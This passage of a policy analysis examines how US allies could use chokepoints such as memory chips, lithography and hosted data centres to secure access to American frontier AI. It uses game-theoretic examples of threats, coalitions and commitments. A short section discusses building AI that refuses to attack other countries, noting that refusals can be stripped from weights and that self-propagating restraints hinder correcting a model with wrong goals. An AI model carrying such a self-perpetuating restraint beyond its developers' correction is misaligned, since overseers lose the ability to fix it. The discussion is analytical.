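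The size of the trade helps explain the result. China's magnet exports to all countries fell by 70% in May 2025 from a year earlier, to less than $60 million, according to TerraDaily. By giving up roughly $140 million of sales that month, China stopped car factories on several continents. A South Korean ban on HBM exports would put about $5.4 billion of monthly sales at risk. China could also risk angering the United States in a way that South Korea cannot, because China does not depend on American troops for protection.

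Even so, the controls were poorly targeted. Batteries International lists falls in imports of 58% for the United States, 73% for South Korea and 47% for Germany, although the dispute was with the United States. An ally that withheld chips or machines would also struggle to target only the United States, since most of these goods pass through other allies' factories before they reach an American data centre.

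### Access to an ally's market

Customers are also an input, since American companies need revenue to pay for data centres. A refusal to buy American models, like the one Macron suggested, is a weak threat while computing is scarce. Suppose a developer earns 10 from French customers and could sell the same computing capacity to others for 9. A French boycott would cost it only 1. If the developer had spare chips, it could serve those other customers anyway, so the boycott would cost it the 10, less the cost of running the models.

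Leicht thinks market size still has some value, because new markets give a developer more demand, higher prices, goodwill with governments, and customers for when it has more chips. But he expects pressure in Washington to serve American companies first, similar to an earlier proposal to give them first refusal on American chips. An allied boycott would then free up capacity that American politicians already wanted for their own voters.

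The threat is stronger against American companies that sell ordinary software or advertising, because nearly all the revenue from a lost sale would have been profit. Brookings observes that access to the European market has changed how large American technology companies behave. The EU also has a law, the Anti-Coercion Instrument, that allows tariffs and other countermeasures against a country that puts it under economic pressure, as Innovation Origins explains.

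Cloud computing shows the limits of this approach. Amazon, Microsoft and Google supply about 70% of the EU's cloud market, according to Dubach's *Krugman, Fable 5, and Europe in Decline?*. Losing that market would hurt the three companies badly, but European banks and hospitals would need years to move their systems to other providers. A tax on the American services would be easier to bear than a ban, and a government could remove it the day after a settlement.

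Leicht would prefer allies to host American data centres in return for guaranteed access to models. This plan would offer an input instead of withholding one. If a developer broke its promise, the ally could cut off the electricity within a day, leaving the developer with an expensive, useless building that it could not quickly move. If the US government ordered developers to restrict access, American technology companies would have a reason to lobby against the order. The ally would have this leverage only once the data centres were open, and only if they were large enough for their owners to miss them.

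### Whether to use these positions as pressure

Brookings argues that allies should not treat machines, materials and memory as a way to put pressure on the United States. It lists these, along with optics, measuring tools and wafers, among the things the United States needs from Europe, Japan and South Korea, but thinks that presenting them as weapons would invite the confrontation allies want to avoid. In its view, mutual dependence should give each side a reason for restraint without threats. Chatham House is more willing to bargain, and suggests that countries become indispensable in one part of the supply chain and trade what they make there for guaranteed long-term access to advanced models.

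Brookings has good reason for caution, since Japan's controls lost it customers and won no early concession. But dependence that allies do not mention restrains the United States only if American officials think about it, and the former officials in Dylan's study apparently did not. Allies could draw attention to the dependence without making a threat, for instance by publishing how many months of American chip production rely on their factories. Chatham House's exchange of supply for access would also sound less hostile than a ban, although it implies that the supply might otherwise stop.

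Allies could carry out most of these threats quickly, because they already license the exports. Refusing licenses would hurt the United States more than anything else they could do short of fully realigning with China. Losing memory chips, repairs or fabrication would matter within weeks or months, but losing new EUV machines might not matter until long after a dispute like the one in June had ended. Public warnings would give American companies time to stockpile memory and parts, as South Korean companies did with photoresist.

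One clear advantage of these threats over building a frontier model is that exports would almost certainly resume once the United States met the demand. ASML and SK hynix want to sell, and their governments want the tax revenue.

The main doubt is whether an ally would go through with a ban if the leader refused its demands. Taiwan is the least likely to do so, since it depends on American help against China. South Korea has to consider the threat from North Korea, and a ban could destroy the Netherlands' most valuable company. Dylan's conditions for leverage are that the leader cannot replace the input, that the leader loses more than the ally, and that the ally can survive the leader's response for long enough. The Netherlands meets only the first with any certainty.

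Threatening a smaller step may therefore give an ally more bargaining power than threatening a full ban. Suppose a ban on memory exports would do 300 units of harm to the United States, but Washington sees only a 2% chance that South Korea would impose one. Washington should concede at most 6 units to prevent it. Delaying each export licence by a month might do only 30 units of harm, but Washington could easily believe there was a 40% chance of that, and should then concede up to 12. China used slow licensing in this way in 2025, and could speed it up again as soon as it had a deal.

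## How the leader can answer, and whether allies can act together

If South Korea slowed its memory exports, Washington would probably retaliate. It could impose tariffs, hold up the Nvidia chips that South Korea's AI programme needs, or share less intelligence. The president could also publicly question whether American troops should stay. A government deciding whether to carry out a threat has to take the likely retaliation into account. Escalation dominance is the ability to answer each step in a dispute with one that hurts the other side more. The United States has this advantage over most of its allies because they depend on it for so much besides AI.

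### How a counter-threat works

Suppose an ally threatens to withhold memory chips unless it gets assured access to the next frontier model. The invented figures below show what each side would gain or lose compared with having no dispute.

- The leader agrees at once: ally +20, leader −20.
- The leader refuses, and then
  - the ally drops its demand: 0 for both;
  - or the ally withholds the chips, and then
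    - the leader gives way: ally +15, leader −35;
    - or the leader punishes the ally until it stops: ally −40, leader −30.

Once the ally is withholding chips, the leader has lost 15. It would lose another 20 by giving way but only another 15 by punishing the ally, for instance in lost sales, so it punishes. The ally can foresee this and would rather drop its demand than lose 40. The leader can foresee that too, so it refuses the demand at the start. The leader's counter-threat means the ally's threat is no longer credible, and neither side carries out its threat.

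If punishing made the leader lose 25 instead of 15, the result would reverse. The leader would give way once the ally stopped the chips, so the ally would be willing to stop them. The leader would then do best to agree at once and lose only 20.

An ally usually has to guess which of these leaders it faces. If p is the probability that the leader would punish, withholding brings the ally an average of

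15(1 − p) − 40p

This is positive only if p is below about 0.27. A counter-threat can therefore deter an ally even if the ally thinks the threat is probably a bluff. If the ally could limit its losses from punishment to 10, it would go ahead at any p below 0.6. Brookings suggests that countries might limit such losses by keeping stocks of chips, using several suppliers, and running software that can move from one cloud provider to another. These measures might let the Netherlands hold out against the United States for a few months, which could be enough if the leader is in a hurry, but they would not let it win a long contest.

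### What Washington has threatened since 2025

Canada faced something close to this game in 2025. In March, Ontario answered new American tariffs with a 25% surcharge on the electricity it sells to Michigan, Minnesota and New York. The next day President Trump said he would double the tariff on Canadian steel and aluminium to 50%. Ontario's premier, Doug Ford, suspended the surcharge within hours in return for a meeting with the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and Trump dropped the increase. In June, Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on large digital companies. Canada withdrew the tax two days later, just before the first payments were due, and the talks resumed. Canada sends about three quarters of its exports to the United States, so it could not expect to win either dispute.

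Trump has also pressed the EU to weaken its digital rules by threatening to put conditions on AI chip exports, according to ECFR's *Why the EU needs an AI foreign policy*. It is harder to tell whether this pressure worked, because the EU has repeatedly delayed parts of its AI Act, but European companies had also asked for delays. In July 2026 a Commission spokesperson said that the EU's "sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation", according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

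One threat failed in January 2026, when Trump announced tariffs on eight European countries that opposed his attempt to acquire Greenland, then dropped the plan four days later, citing a framework he had worked out with NATO's secretary general. The EU already had retaliatory tariffs on €93 billion of American goods ready from an earlier dispute, and France wanted to go further and use the Anti-Coercion Instrument. Unlike Ontario, the Europeans had a large joint reply that was nearly ready to use. But share prices had also fallen sharply and some Republicans in Congress objected, so the European reply may not have been decisive.

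### When the leader is bluffing

Some American counter-threats would hurt the United States more than others. Brookings expects that Washington might respond to a middle-power AI project with conditions on chip licences, stricter terms in cloud contracts, pressure through security ties, or tariffs under Section 232, a law that allows them on national security grounds. Tariffs on memory or chipmaking machines would raise the price of American data centres, so Washington would have reason to hesitate. Refusing chip licences would do much less harm while chips are scarce, because Nvidia can sell them to somebody else, so allies have more reason to take that threat seriously.

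If the United States ended a defence commitment, it would lose bases and partners that it needs against China, and the abandoned ally might consider acquiring nuclear weapons. But a president can cast doubt on the commitment with a single remark, and that doubt harms the ally even if no troops leave. Suppose American protection is worth 1,000 to an ally, and the ally hopes to gain 20 from a demand over AI. If the dispute raises the chance of losing that protection by two percentage points, the ally's expected loss is also 20, which cancels out the gain.

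Coercion also hurts the leader later, because allies learn from it. In a Wired report summarised by Longreads, the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman found that American pressure is pushing allies to look into technological independence despite the expense. Dylan found that a similar worry, along with Biden's attachment to alliances, restrained Washington in the talks over ASML. An administration can more easily carry out coercive threats if it cares less about alliances or expects to leave office before its allies have found substitutes.

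The leader may also punish one ally to discourage others. A leader that loses 40 by punishing and 35 by giving way is bluffing when it threatens a single ally. But if two more allies would make the same demand after it gave way, it would lose 75 by giving way, so it would punish the first ally. An ally judging whether Washington is bluffing therefore has to consider which other allies might make the same demand. Several allies may each wait for another to go first, and each may be right that going first is a mistake.

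### The proposal to pool

One argument for acting together is that allies could combine their assets. After the June ban, the investor Judith Dada listed in The Economist what a group of middle powers could contribute: ASML in the Netherlands, high-bandwidth memory in South Korea, chipmaking equipment in Japan, energy in Canada and Norway, industrial data in Germany, and talent and security expertise in Britain. guywj took up the idea as an alternative to Leicht's $500 billion model project. The countries would form a coalition and bargain jointly with these assets for access to American frontier models. If the coalition fell apart, its members would have learned this without spending much. If it held together but the United States still refused access, they could use the same organisation to build a model.

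The argument is strongest on cost, because the inputs already exist, whereas a project to build a model could spend its whole budget and fail. Winter-Levy and colleagues also judge that a position at a supply-chain chokepoint is useful in almost every future they consider, and most useful in those where AI most threatens middle powers.

Still, some assets on the list work better as offers than as threats. A government can stop machines and memory chips at the border, but German factory data, Norwegian electricity and British researchers are mainly things that American companies would like more of. Canada could cut off electricity that it already exports, but Ontario's experience is discouraging. Taiwan, whose chip factories matter most, is not on the list.

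It is also uncertain which allies would join. Leicht thinks it unlikely that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join a coalition to build a frontier model, because of their ties to Washington and their need for its protection. Those reasons apply at least as strongly to a coalition meant to pressure the United States. That would leave the EU, Canada and Australia as the likely members. They would have ASML, but not South Korea's memory chips or Japan's materials. Leicht adds that relations with Washington can worsen quickly, as Canada's have, and that another ban or two might persuade the other allies to join.

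### Why a joint threat can be stronger

Allies add little harm by combining chokepoints when a product needs all of them. A complete AI processor needs memory and an advanced chip, which is made with ASML's machines and Japanese photoresist. If the supply of any one of these stopped for long enough, fewer processors would be made, and stopping a second would do little further damage. Combining adds more harm when allies sell goods that can replace one another. If the Netherlands alone stopped selling DUV machines, chipmakers could buy some from Nikon in Japan, but they would have no other supplier if Japan stopped too.

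The larger gain from a coalition is that punishment hurts the leader more. Suppose five allies make the demand from the earlier game together. If every figure is five times as large, the leader would lose 175 by giving way and 150 by punishing all five, so it would still punish them. But punishing five allies may hurt the leader more than five times as much as punishing one. American importers can avoid a tariff on one ally by buying from another, and Nvidia can replace one lost market more easily than five. The United States could also manage without one ally against China, but hardly without all of them. If the damage from the punishment itself rose from 15 to 25 per ally, the leader would lose 200 in total by punishing all five, so it would give way.

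The leader's answer is to avoid fighting all five at once.

### How separate deals undo a coalition

Washington can offer one member a private bargain and punish whoever is left. The table shows invented payoffs for a coalition of two:

| | South Korea holds out | South Korea settles |
|---|---|---|
| **The Netherlands holds out** | 30 each | Netherlands −20, South Korea 40 |
| **The Netherlands settles** | Netherlands 40, South Korea −20 | 5 each |

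If South Korea holds out, the Netherlands gets 30 by holding out too, but 40 by settling first. If South Korea settles, the Netherlands loses 20 by holding out alone, but gains 5 by settling as well. The Netherlands is better off settling in either case, and so is South Korea. Both therefore settle and get 5 each, although they would have got 30 each if both had held out. Since both settle, the United States never has to give either of them the 40 it offered for settling first.

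As an example, Leicht says such an offer to Britain might include large investments in data centres and a broad exemption from export controls. According to *In the Race for AI Supremacy*, from AI Frontiers, the United States and China both have an established practice of making exclusive deals of this kind, trading AI access for a country's resources or factories. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* expects that Washington might see an independent group of middle powers as a security problem and make bilateral deals to stop it from forming.

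Unequal treatment can divide a group even when nobody intends it to. In its last days, the Biden administration announced limits on AI chip exports to 18 EU member states, by ECFR's count, but exempted others such as Germany, France and the Netherlands. The members with the most bargaining power were exempt, so they had less reason to object than the rest. ECFR describes the EU's reaction as muted.

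### What coordination exists

By late 2026 middle powers were cooperating on AI, mostly to test models, share information and buy or use AI. Britain said in April that it would work with France, Germany and Canada on AI security, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Its AI Security Institute had tested Mythos, and other governments wanted to learn from it. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* argues that Britain and Canada should go further and deploy AI together, since neither has enough scale alone.

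An international network of AI testing bodies links the EU, Britain, Japan, Kenya and others, but Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) notes that it is "not designed for political action". The United States is also nominally a member, so the others could hardly use the network to plan pressure on Washington. Chatham House would rather have middle powers negotiate as a bloc with the AI companies, which want governments to trust their products and want to avoid a widespread cyber crisis. That would be easier than confronting the US government, but it would not have helped in June, when Anthropic wanted to restore access and could not.

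Few middle powers have binding rules they could bargain with. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found that only 22% of the relevant provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample required developers to have their models evaluated, and almost no evaluation body had the power to act on its findings.

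Many proposals would have Britain bring the others together. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (October 2026) argues that other middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate and that Britain should help them do so. An earlier Chatham House paper, *What the Burnham government should do in its foreign policy* (2026), recommends making "coalitions of the willing" an overarching aim, including during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Britain has recently done this outside AI. In April 2026 it refused to support an American naval blockade during the conflict with Iran and brought together more than 40 countries to look for a peaceful way to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, according to the University of Bath's *The UK and Canada*.

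Britain's other aims conflict with building a coalition that threatens the United States. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, wants Britain to use the G20 presidency to secure global safeguards against losing control of AI, and points out that this requires both the United States and China. A government that needs American agreement on safety in 2027 will be reluctant to organise an embargo. British Progress' *The new AI taskforce should have one mission* recommends a more national approach, in which Britain makes its continued access useful to Washington and the AI companies while preparing to lose it. The EU sent its own delegation to Washington after the June ban to arrange talks on frontier models, chips and cybersecurity, and pursued access to Mythos directly with Anthropic.

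These efforts are sensible for each government, and they aren't a betrayal, since the allies have not formed a coalition. But they create separate channels that Washington could use to divide a coalition if one formed later.

### What might hold a coalition together

Members could use deposits to deter each other from settling alone. Suppose the Netherlands and South Korea each deposit 15. If one settles alone, it forfeits its deposit to the other. If both settle, both deposits go to a project from which neither can recover the money. Settling alone now brings 25 instead of 40, which is less than the 30 each gets if both hold out. If one settles, the other loses only 5 by holding out, because it receives the forfeited deposit, but would lose 10 by settling too. Each therefore does better by holding out, whatever the other does.

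The United States could respond with a bigger offer to one member. If meeting the joint demand would cost it 60, it could pay that member almost 60 and still save money. The deposit would have to be more than 30 to prevent this, so a coalition that asks for more also needs stronger ties.

The irrevocable contributions in Leicht's plan would work as such a deposit. The Brookings proposal would make access to shared computers and to other members' public contracts depend on continued contributions. Access to the contracts could be worth a lot, since public authorities in the EU alone buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year. But members could still work with American companies unless an arrangement endangered the coalition's security, and Britain and its partners might disagree about whether an American offer of data centres would do so.

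A common fund could also compensate the companies that lose sales. Without an advance promise to share such losses, the member with the most effective threat has the best reason to refuse to use it. For example, if South Korea halved its HBM exports for three months, it would put about $8 billion of revenue at risk, at the third-quarter rate. Its government would find this easier to defend at home if Europe, Japan and Canada had promised in advance to share the loss.

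Automatic triggers address a different weakness: every government will want to wait when the United States punishes somebody else. Members could agree that if Washington cut off one of them from frontier models, all would take an extra month to process each export licence. The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument is not automatic. The Commission must first investigate, and a qualified majority of governments must agree, although a single member cannot block it. A trigger would need to be defined narrowly enough that an ordinary dispute over steel did not set it off, and the delays would need to end once access returned.

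Joint licensing would go furthest. If exports of certain machines, materials and memory chips to the United States needed the consent of several members, no single member could end the dispute early in return for concessions from Washington. The United States and its allies accepted a similar arrangement during the Cold War through CoCom, a committee that restricted exports to communist countries and let any member veto an exception. But a coalition of middle powers would lack the American leadership and common enemy that CoCom had. The Dutch government would have to give other countries a veto over sales by its most valuable company while it is asking Congress not to interfere with those sales. It would be unlikely to agree unless Japan and South Korea put their own licences under the same rule.

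## Making a concession last after the threat has faded

A leading country can credibly promise an ally only what it will still want to give once it is stronger. Suppose South Korea and its partners stayed united, slowed their exports and won a promise of assured access to American frontier models. By 2029, new factories elsewhere might make enough memory for American companies to do without South Korea's. Washington could then break the promise and South Korea could not punish it, as both governments would know when they signed.

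### Payment now or a promise for later

A simple formula shows what a doubtful promise is worth. Suppose a concession brings the ally 20 a year, and s is the chance that it survives from one year to the next. If waiting a year makes any benefit worth a tenth less, the total value today is

20/(1 − 0.9s)

Consider a concession of 20 a year to an ally that values each year's benefit at 90% of the previous year's. If the concession is certain to last, it is worth 200 in total. If it has an 80% chance of surviving each year, it is worth 71, and with a 95% chance it is worth 138. Raising the chance from 80% to 95% therefore helps the ally almost as much as doubling the concession to 40 a year, which would be worth 143. An ally with little bargaining power may do better to use it to make a modest concession more likely to last than to ask for a bigger one.

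The ally can also ask for payment up front. Suppose the concession costs the leader as much as it brings the ally. A leader that intends to keep its word would rather pay 100 now than 20 a year forever, which would cost it 200 in present value. A leader that intends to stop after two years would refuse to pay 100 now, because the yearly payments would cost it only 38. By offering the choice, the ally can learn something about whether the leader intends to keep its word, though a sincere government may lose the next election and its successor may not keep the promise.

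Some immediate concessions last longer than others. If American engineers teach a Japanese company how to train better models, Washington cannot take the knowledge back. A copy of a model's weights will keep running on the ally's computers, but it may fall behind within months. Chips on allied soil stay useful for several years, and shares in an American developer might gain value as its lead grows. A promise of future access, or of consultation before the next ban, gives the ally nothing it can keep. Consultation takes little effort to continue, so it is more likely to last, but the leader can ignore the ally's advice.

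Allies cannot rely on immediate concessions alone, because what they most want is next year's model, which doesn't exist yet. They need a way to ensure that withholding it would hurt the leader.

### Data centres as security

Leicht's plan to host American data centres in exchange for access is one way to make a concession last. The allied government would sign a long-term agreement with a major developer, which would get cheap or guaranteed electricity. In return, the developer would supply the government directly and accept standard guarantees in its contracts with local companies. Ordinary subscriptions offer no such security, since customers usually cannot enforce the terms and developers still experiment with prices and products. OpenAI already makes deals with countries under its Stargate programme, but most are too small to supply a whole economy.

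Access could get worse in three ways, and Leicht has a remedy for each. A developer might raise its prices or supply a weaker model, so the ally should be able to run several developers' models in the same data centres. A developer might ration access to save chips for training or for American customers. The ally cannot stockpile AI as it can oil, so it should buy from several suppliers in different places. In case access ends altogether, Leicht recommends secure national data centres for defence work, and a developer somewhat behind the frontier, such as Mistral, as a joint European fallback.

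The ally's control over the electricity helps mainly against a complete cut-off of its access. Once its access has ended, the ally loses little by switching off the power, so the threat is believable. If the service is only slow or expensive, switching off the power would end what service the ally still has. A complete cut-off is also easy to see, whereas the ally can hardly tell a real shortage of chips from an excuse. It could more easily check a promise that its own users will get a fixed share of the chips in a particular building.

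Even if the developer keeps its word, Washington might still cut off access, as it did in June. The ally would then depend on the lobbying that Leicht expects from American technology companies that have invested in the data centres. Forethought thinks developers might welcome data centres abroad, because the centres would strengthen their position in disputes with their own government.

The more the companies stood to lose, the harder they would lobby. Suppose a developer has 100 units of computing, adds 25 every quarter and keeps 10 on an ally's soil. Losing those 10 would set it back by about five weeks. Losing 50 would set it back by six months, but a developer would hesitate to put half its computing in one foreign country. Thieves might also steal a model's weights from a poorly protected site, and Leicht warns that many countries have not begun to think about securing their sites.

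The chips also lose value as they age. Suppose an allied data centre is worth 100 to its American owners today and loses a third of its value each year, while the American gain from breaking the deal starts at 40 and grows by a quarter each year. After one year the data centre is worth 67 and the gain is 50, so the deal holds. After two years the data centre is worth 44 and the gain is 62, so the risk of losing the data centre is no longer enough to deter the Americans from breaking the deal. The ally could prevent this by tying the cheap electricity to regular deliveries of new chips.

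The UK-US Tech Prosperity Deal, Leicht's own model for such agreements, covered much of what he recommends. But Leicht acknowledges in *Forging a Pax Silica* that Washington reportedly stopped carrying out its side, apparently to win British concessions on unrelated trade and foreign policy issues. An ally is most exposed in the years between signing an agreement and the opening of the data centres that are supposed to enforce it.

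### Deposits, shares and off switches

The United States could also commit itself by putting something valuable at risk. *Demonstrating Restraint* examines this for adversaries, but two of the difficulties it finds also apply to allies. A penalty that looks large today may be trivial to a country that AI has made far richer. And a government's intentions can change, because new people take office or because power changes the people already there.

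These difficulties weaken several familiar ways of showing good faith. A president who breaks a public promise may lose some reputation, but American voters might not mind a broken promise to foreigners, and a dominant United States might not care what other countries thought. Spending money on a gesture doesn't help much either. A government that planned to break its word once it was strong enough would make the same gesture, because it would have even more to gain from being trusted until then.

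A deposit works better, because the United States would lose it only by breaking the agreement. The usual problem with a deposit is when to return it, since the United States could wait until it had its money back and then break the agreement. *Demonstrating Restraint* suggests using AI chips as the deposit. The United States would keep a large number of them in a country it does not control and use them remotely, so it could leave them there indefinitely. If it broke the agreement, the host could seize or destroy them. Leicht's data centres are a commercial version of this arrangement.

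The host could easily check that the chips were there, but deciding how many were enough would be harder, and the deposit would have to grow with the American economy. A much stronger United States might also take the chips back by force, unless the host could destroy them first. But allies need a smaller deposit than adversaries do, because Washington would gain less by withholding a model from Japan than by subduing China.

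Forethought proposes that allies invest billions or even trillions in American AI companies in return for guaranteed access. Shares have an advantage over a fixed deposit because their value grows with the leader's success. If an ally owns 2% of a developer whose value rises from 1,000 to 10,000, its stake rises from 20 to 200. That would compensate the ally for some of its decline, but dividends would not protect its power grid from an attacker with a better model.

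Owning shares would not by itself secure access. The company would have to guarantee access separately, and the ally could not easily check whether it kept better models for itself or the US government. Washington could override the guarantee or force the ally to sell, since American law lets the president block or unwind foreign investments on national security grounds. Doing so would frighten other foreign investors, whose money matters to companies that need enormous amounts of capital. Some allies may not want shares anyway. The EU is unlikely to take stakes in AI developers, according to Axios' account of an interview with Virkkunen, *5 takeaways from Europe's tech chief on AI* (2026).

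Forethought also describes a much more drastic arrangement, for a time when governments fully understand what advanced AI can do. Allies would keep supplying chips to the United States in exchange for access to AI, and would have the means to destroy American data centres if Washington withdrew that access. If the data centres are worth 1,000 to the United States and it would gain 100 by ending access, it should keep the agreement when it sees more than a 10% chance that the allies would destroy them in response. But if superintelligence raised the gain to 2,000, even certain destruction would not be enough to deter the United States from ending access.

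An ally would have good reason not to use such a switch. Destroying the data centres would not bring the models back, and could start a war with the country whose troops protect the ally. An automatic switch would remove that hesitation but might react to the wrong event. In June it could have destroyed data centres over a jailbreak dispute that ended within three weeks. The allies would also have to confirm, without setting off the switch, that it worked, that American engineers had not disabled it, and that it covered every important data centre, including secret ones. Washington would be unlikely to agree to any of this while it could get chips on easier terms.

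### AI that refuses to subdue other countries

As a last resort, Forethought proposes that allies demand that American superintelligence be built to refuse to attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. In another version, it would also preserve their equal access to frontier AI. Forethought sees some reason for Washington to accept. The United States could still become as rich as it liked and would give up only conquests it does not want, while other countries would have less reason to threaten its data centres.

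But the United States could undo the restraint by retraining the AI, switching it off, building another or sending soldiers to the data centre. Forethought concludes that a truly binding guarantee would require Americans to hand over military and political power to an AI permanently, which they might consider insane. *Demonstrating Restraint* adds that anyone with a model's weights can cheaply remove its refusals. A model that refused to plan an attack might still invent something useful for one, or help to build a successor without the restraint. Developers could try to make each model pass the restraint on to the next, but that would make it harder to correct a model with the wrong goals.

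Allies could not verify such a guarantee with present methods. They would have to check every advanced American system they knew of and rule out the existence of any others. Even if the AI behaved as promised, they would need to be sure that no group of people and other AI systems could overpower it. Forethought compares making that judgment to predicting who would win a civil war.

American developers could take a weaker measure now by writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the published documents that set out how they intend their models to behave. The government could also adopt a public procedure for changing the specifications of the models it uses. A later government could still remove the rule, but it would have to do so openly or risk discovery. Forethought wants allies to press for such transparency early, because they will have less influence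 later. For the Netherlands or Japan, which do not expect an American attack, a rule about access would be worth more than one about sovereignty, but it would be harder to write because a developer could always cite a shortage of chips as a reason for limiting access.

### The dispute over integration

Leicht hopes that allies can avoid needing special guarantees by becoming part of the American AI industry. In *Forging a Pax Silica*, he argues that neither shared values nor strategic logic has kept alliances stable through changes of government. An alliance in which each side supplies technology that the other needs would offer fewer unconditional assurances but would be more reliable as long as allies had something to sell. He also thinks it would be easier to defend at home. German voters would probably rather make industrial components using American AI than pay for a German frontier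 model.

*“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (Caffarra, 2026) recounts how Leicht's later essay, *Alliance Engine*, applies this idea to factories. American developers would supply the models, and Europe would supply manufacturing, industrial data and expertise. Governments would encourage joint ventures and relax their rules on industrial data. Neither side could take the other's share, because each would need the other.

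Cristina Caffarra, a competition economist, thinks this would extend Europe's dependence from the cloud into the factory. A model that helps run a factory would need access to its processes, trade secrets, customer contracts and prices, and would run on an American company's computers. In *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* (2026), Caffarra argues that profits go to whoever has the better outside options, and that a factory built around one model has none. Contracts would not help for long, because circumstances change and the stronger side reopens the terms. Europeans also expected fair treatment from app stores because the stores needed apps, but developers had only two stores to choose from, while the stores had 2 million apps.

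In that example, there were many app developers and only a few stores, so each developer needed the stores much more than the stores needed any one developer. Most European manufacturers would be in the same position with a few American AI companies, but ASML would not, since no other company makes EUV machines.

Forethought gives two reasons why factory owners might still do well. Companies that make a general-purpose technology often capture only a small part of the value it creates, and several AI developers might compete on price. Most of the factories, workers and expertise that AI needs to be useful are also outside the United States. Competition between developers would weaken Caffarra's argument if a factory could change models easily, but it would not protect the factory from Washington, which can stop all the American developers at once. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects that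 technological dependence may overtake security as America's greatest source of leverage over Europe.

### Whose cost of separation grows faster

In *How uncertainty about outside options impedes international cooperation*, the political scientist Johannes Urpelainen (2012) uses a model to show when integration protects the weaker partner and when it traps that partner. The model compares shallow cooperation, which states can reverse fairly easily, with deep cooperation, which produces more but requires changes that are hard to undo. Each state starts with a payoff of zero on its own. Once deep cooperation begins, each would do worse alone than before, because it has reorganised its economy around the other. The two then bargain over the benefits and split the difference.

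Let B be the joint benefit, a the ally's cost of separating and l the leader's. The ally gets

½(B − a + l)

and the leader gets the rest. Suppose B is 100 for deep integration, while a shallow deal would produce 40 and give each side 20. The outcome of deep integration then depends on the two costs:

| Ally's cost of separating | Leader's cost of separating | Ally gets | Leader gets |
|---|---|---|---|
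| 20 | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| 80 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 150 | 20 | −15 | 115 |
| 150 | 130 | 40 | 60 |

The ally does well when the two costs are close, even if both are high. When the ally's cost exceeds the leader's by 60, the ally gets no more than it would from a shallow deal. When the difference is larger than B, the ally would have been better off without any deal, even though integration has made the two countries richer in total. Leicht is therefore right if integration makes the United States and the ally dependent at about the same rate, and Caffarra is right if the ally's dependence grows much faster.

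Simply using more American AI probably favours the United States. Forethought recommends wide adoption because it makes cutting off an ally more expensive for AI companies. But a developer short of chips could sell most of that capacity to somebody else, while the ally's hospitals and factories would have to rebuild their systems. Industrial integration is less one-sided if an American company develops products that only a particular group of German factories can make, but this lasts only until the company has learned enough to make them elsewhere.

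Leicht recognises that allies may fear their advantage won't last, because the United States wants their chipmaking skills but is also trying to recreate them at home. If ASML helped to build and eventually develop EUV machines in America, the Netherlands would be giving away its advantage. European companies have already seen this happen in China, where they sold machinery to customers who learned to make it themselves. Leicht also expects the politics to become harder when an agreement covers 20% of an ally's economy instead of 1%.

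The table assumes that the ally can make counter-offers. If the leader makes all the offers, it can push the ally's payoff down to what the ally would get by separating, which is −150 in both of the last two rows. The leader's dependence on the ally then doesn't improve the ally's terms. An ally in this position should mainly try to limit what it would lose by leaving, for instance by running software that works with several models and keeping an open-weight model ready.

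Compensating the ally in advance could make even an unequal deal worthwhile for it. In the third row, the ally would need at least 15 before signing to be no worse off than with no deal, and 35 to do as well as under the shallow deal. The leader could easily provide either amount. Bosticco (2026) argues in *Why the United States Needs Europe* that Washington should offer allies a stake in new technology instead of exploiting their dependence, because it needs their help to outcompete China.

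But Urpelainen shows that such payments are hard to arrange when neither side knows how dependent the other would become. A state that could leave easily has a reason to pretend that it could not, either to receive compensation or to avoid paying it. The United States could exaggerate how much it would rely on European factories, and Europeans could not easily check how soon it might replace them. As a result, states often settle for shallow cooperation, and the more vulnerable one sometimes pays the other. Canada made most of the concessions in the talks that led to its 1988 free trade agreement with the United States. Canadian opponents of the agreement had warned that once industry had adapted to it, Washington could get whatever it wanted by threatening to cancel.

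Urpelainen considers giving an international body control over the cooperation, so that neither state can reopen the terms. This works best when members only have to contribute at the beginning, as with a common aid fund. Even then, powerful members find informal ways to influence decisions, as they have at the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. A body running a jointly owned data centre could enforce rules about who used its chips, but it could not make Washington send it the next model.
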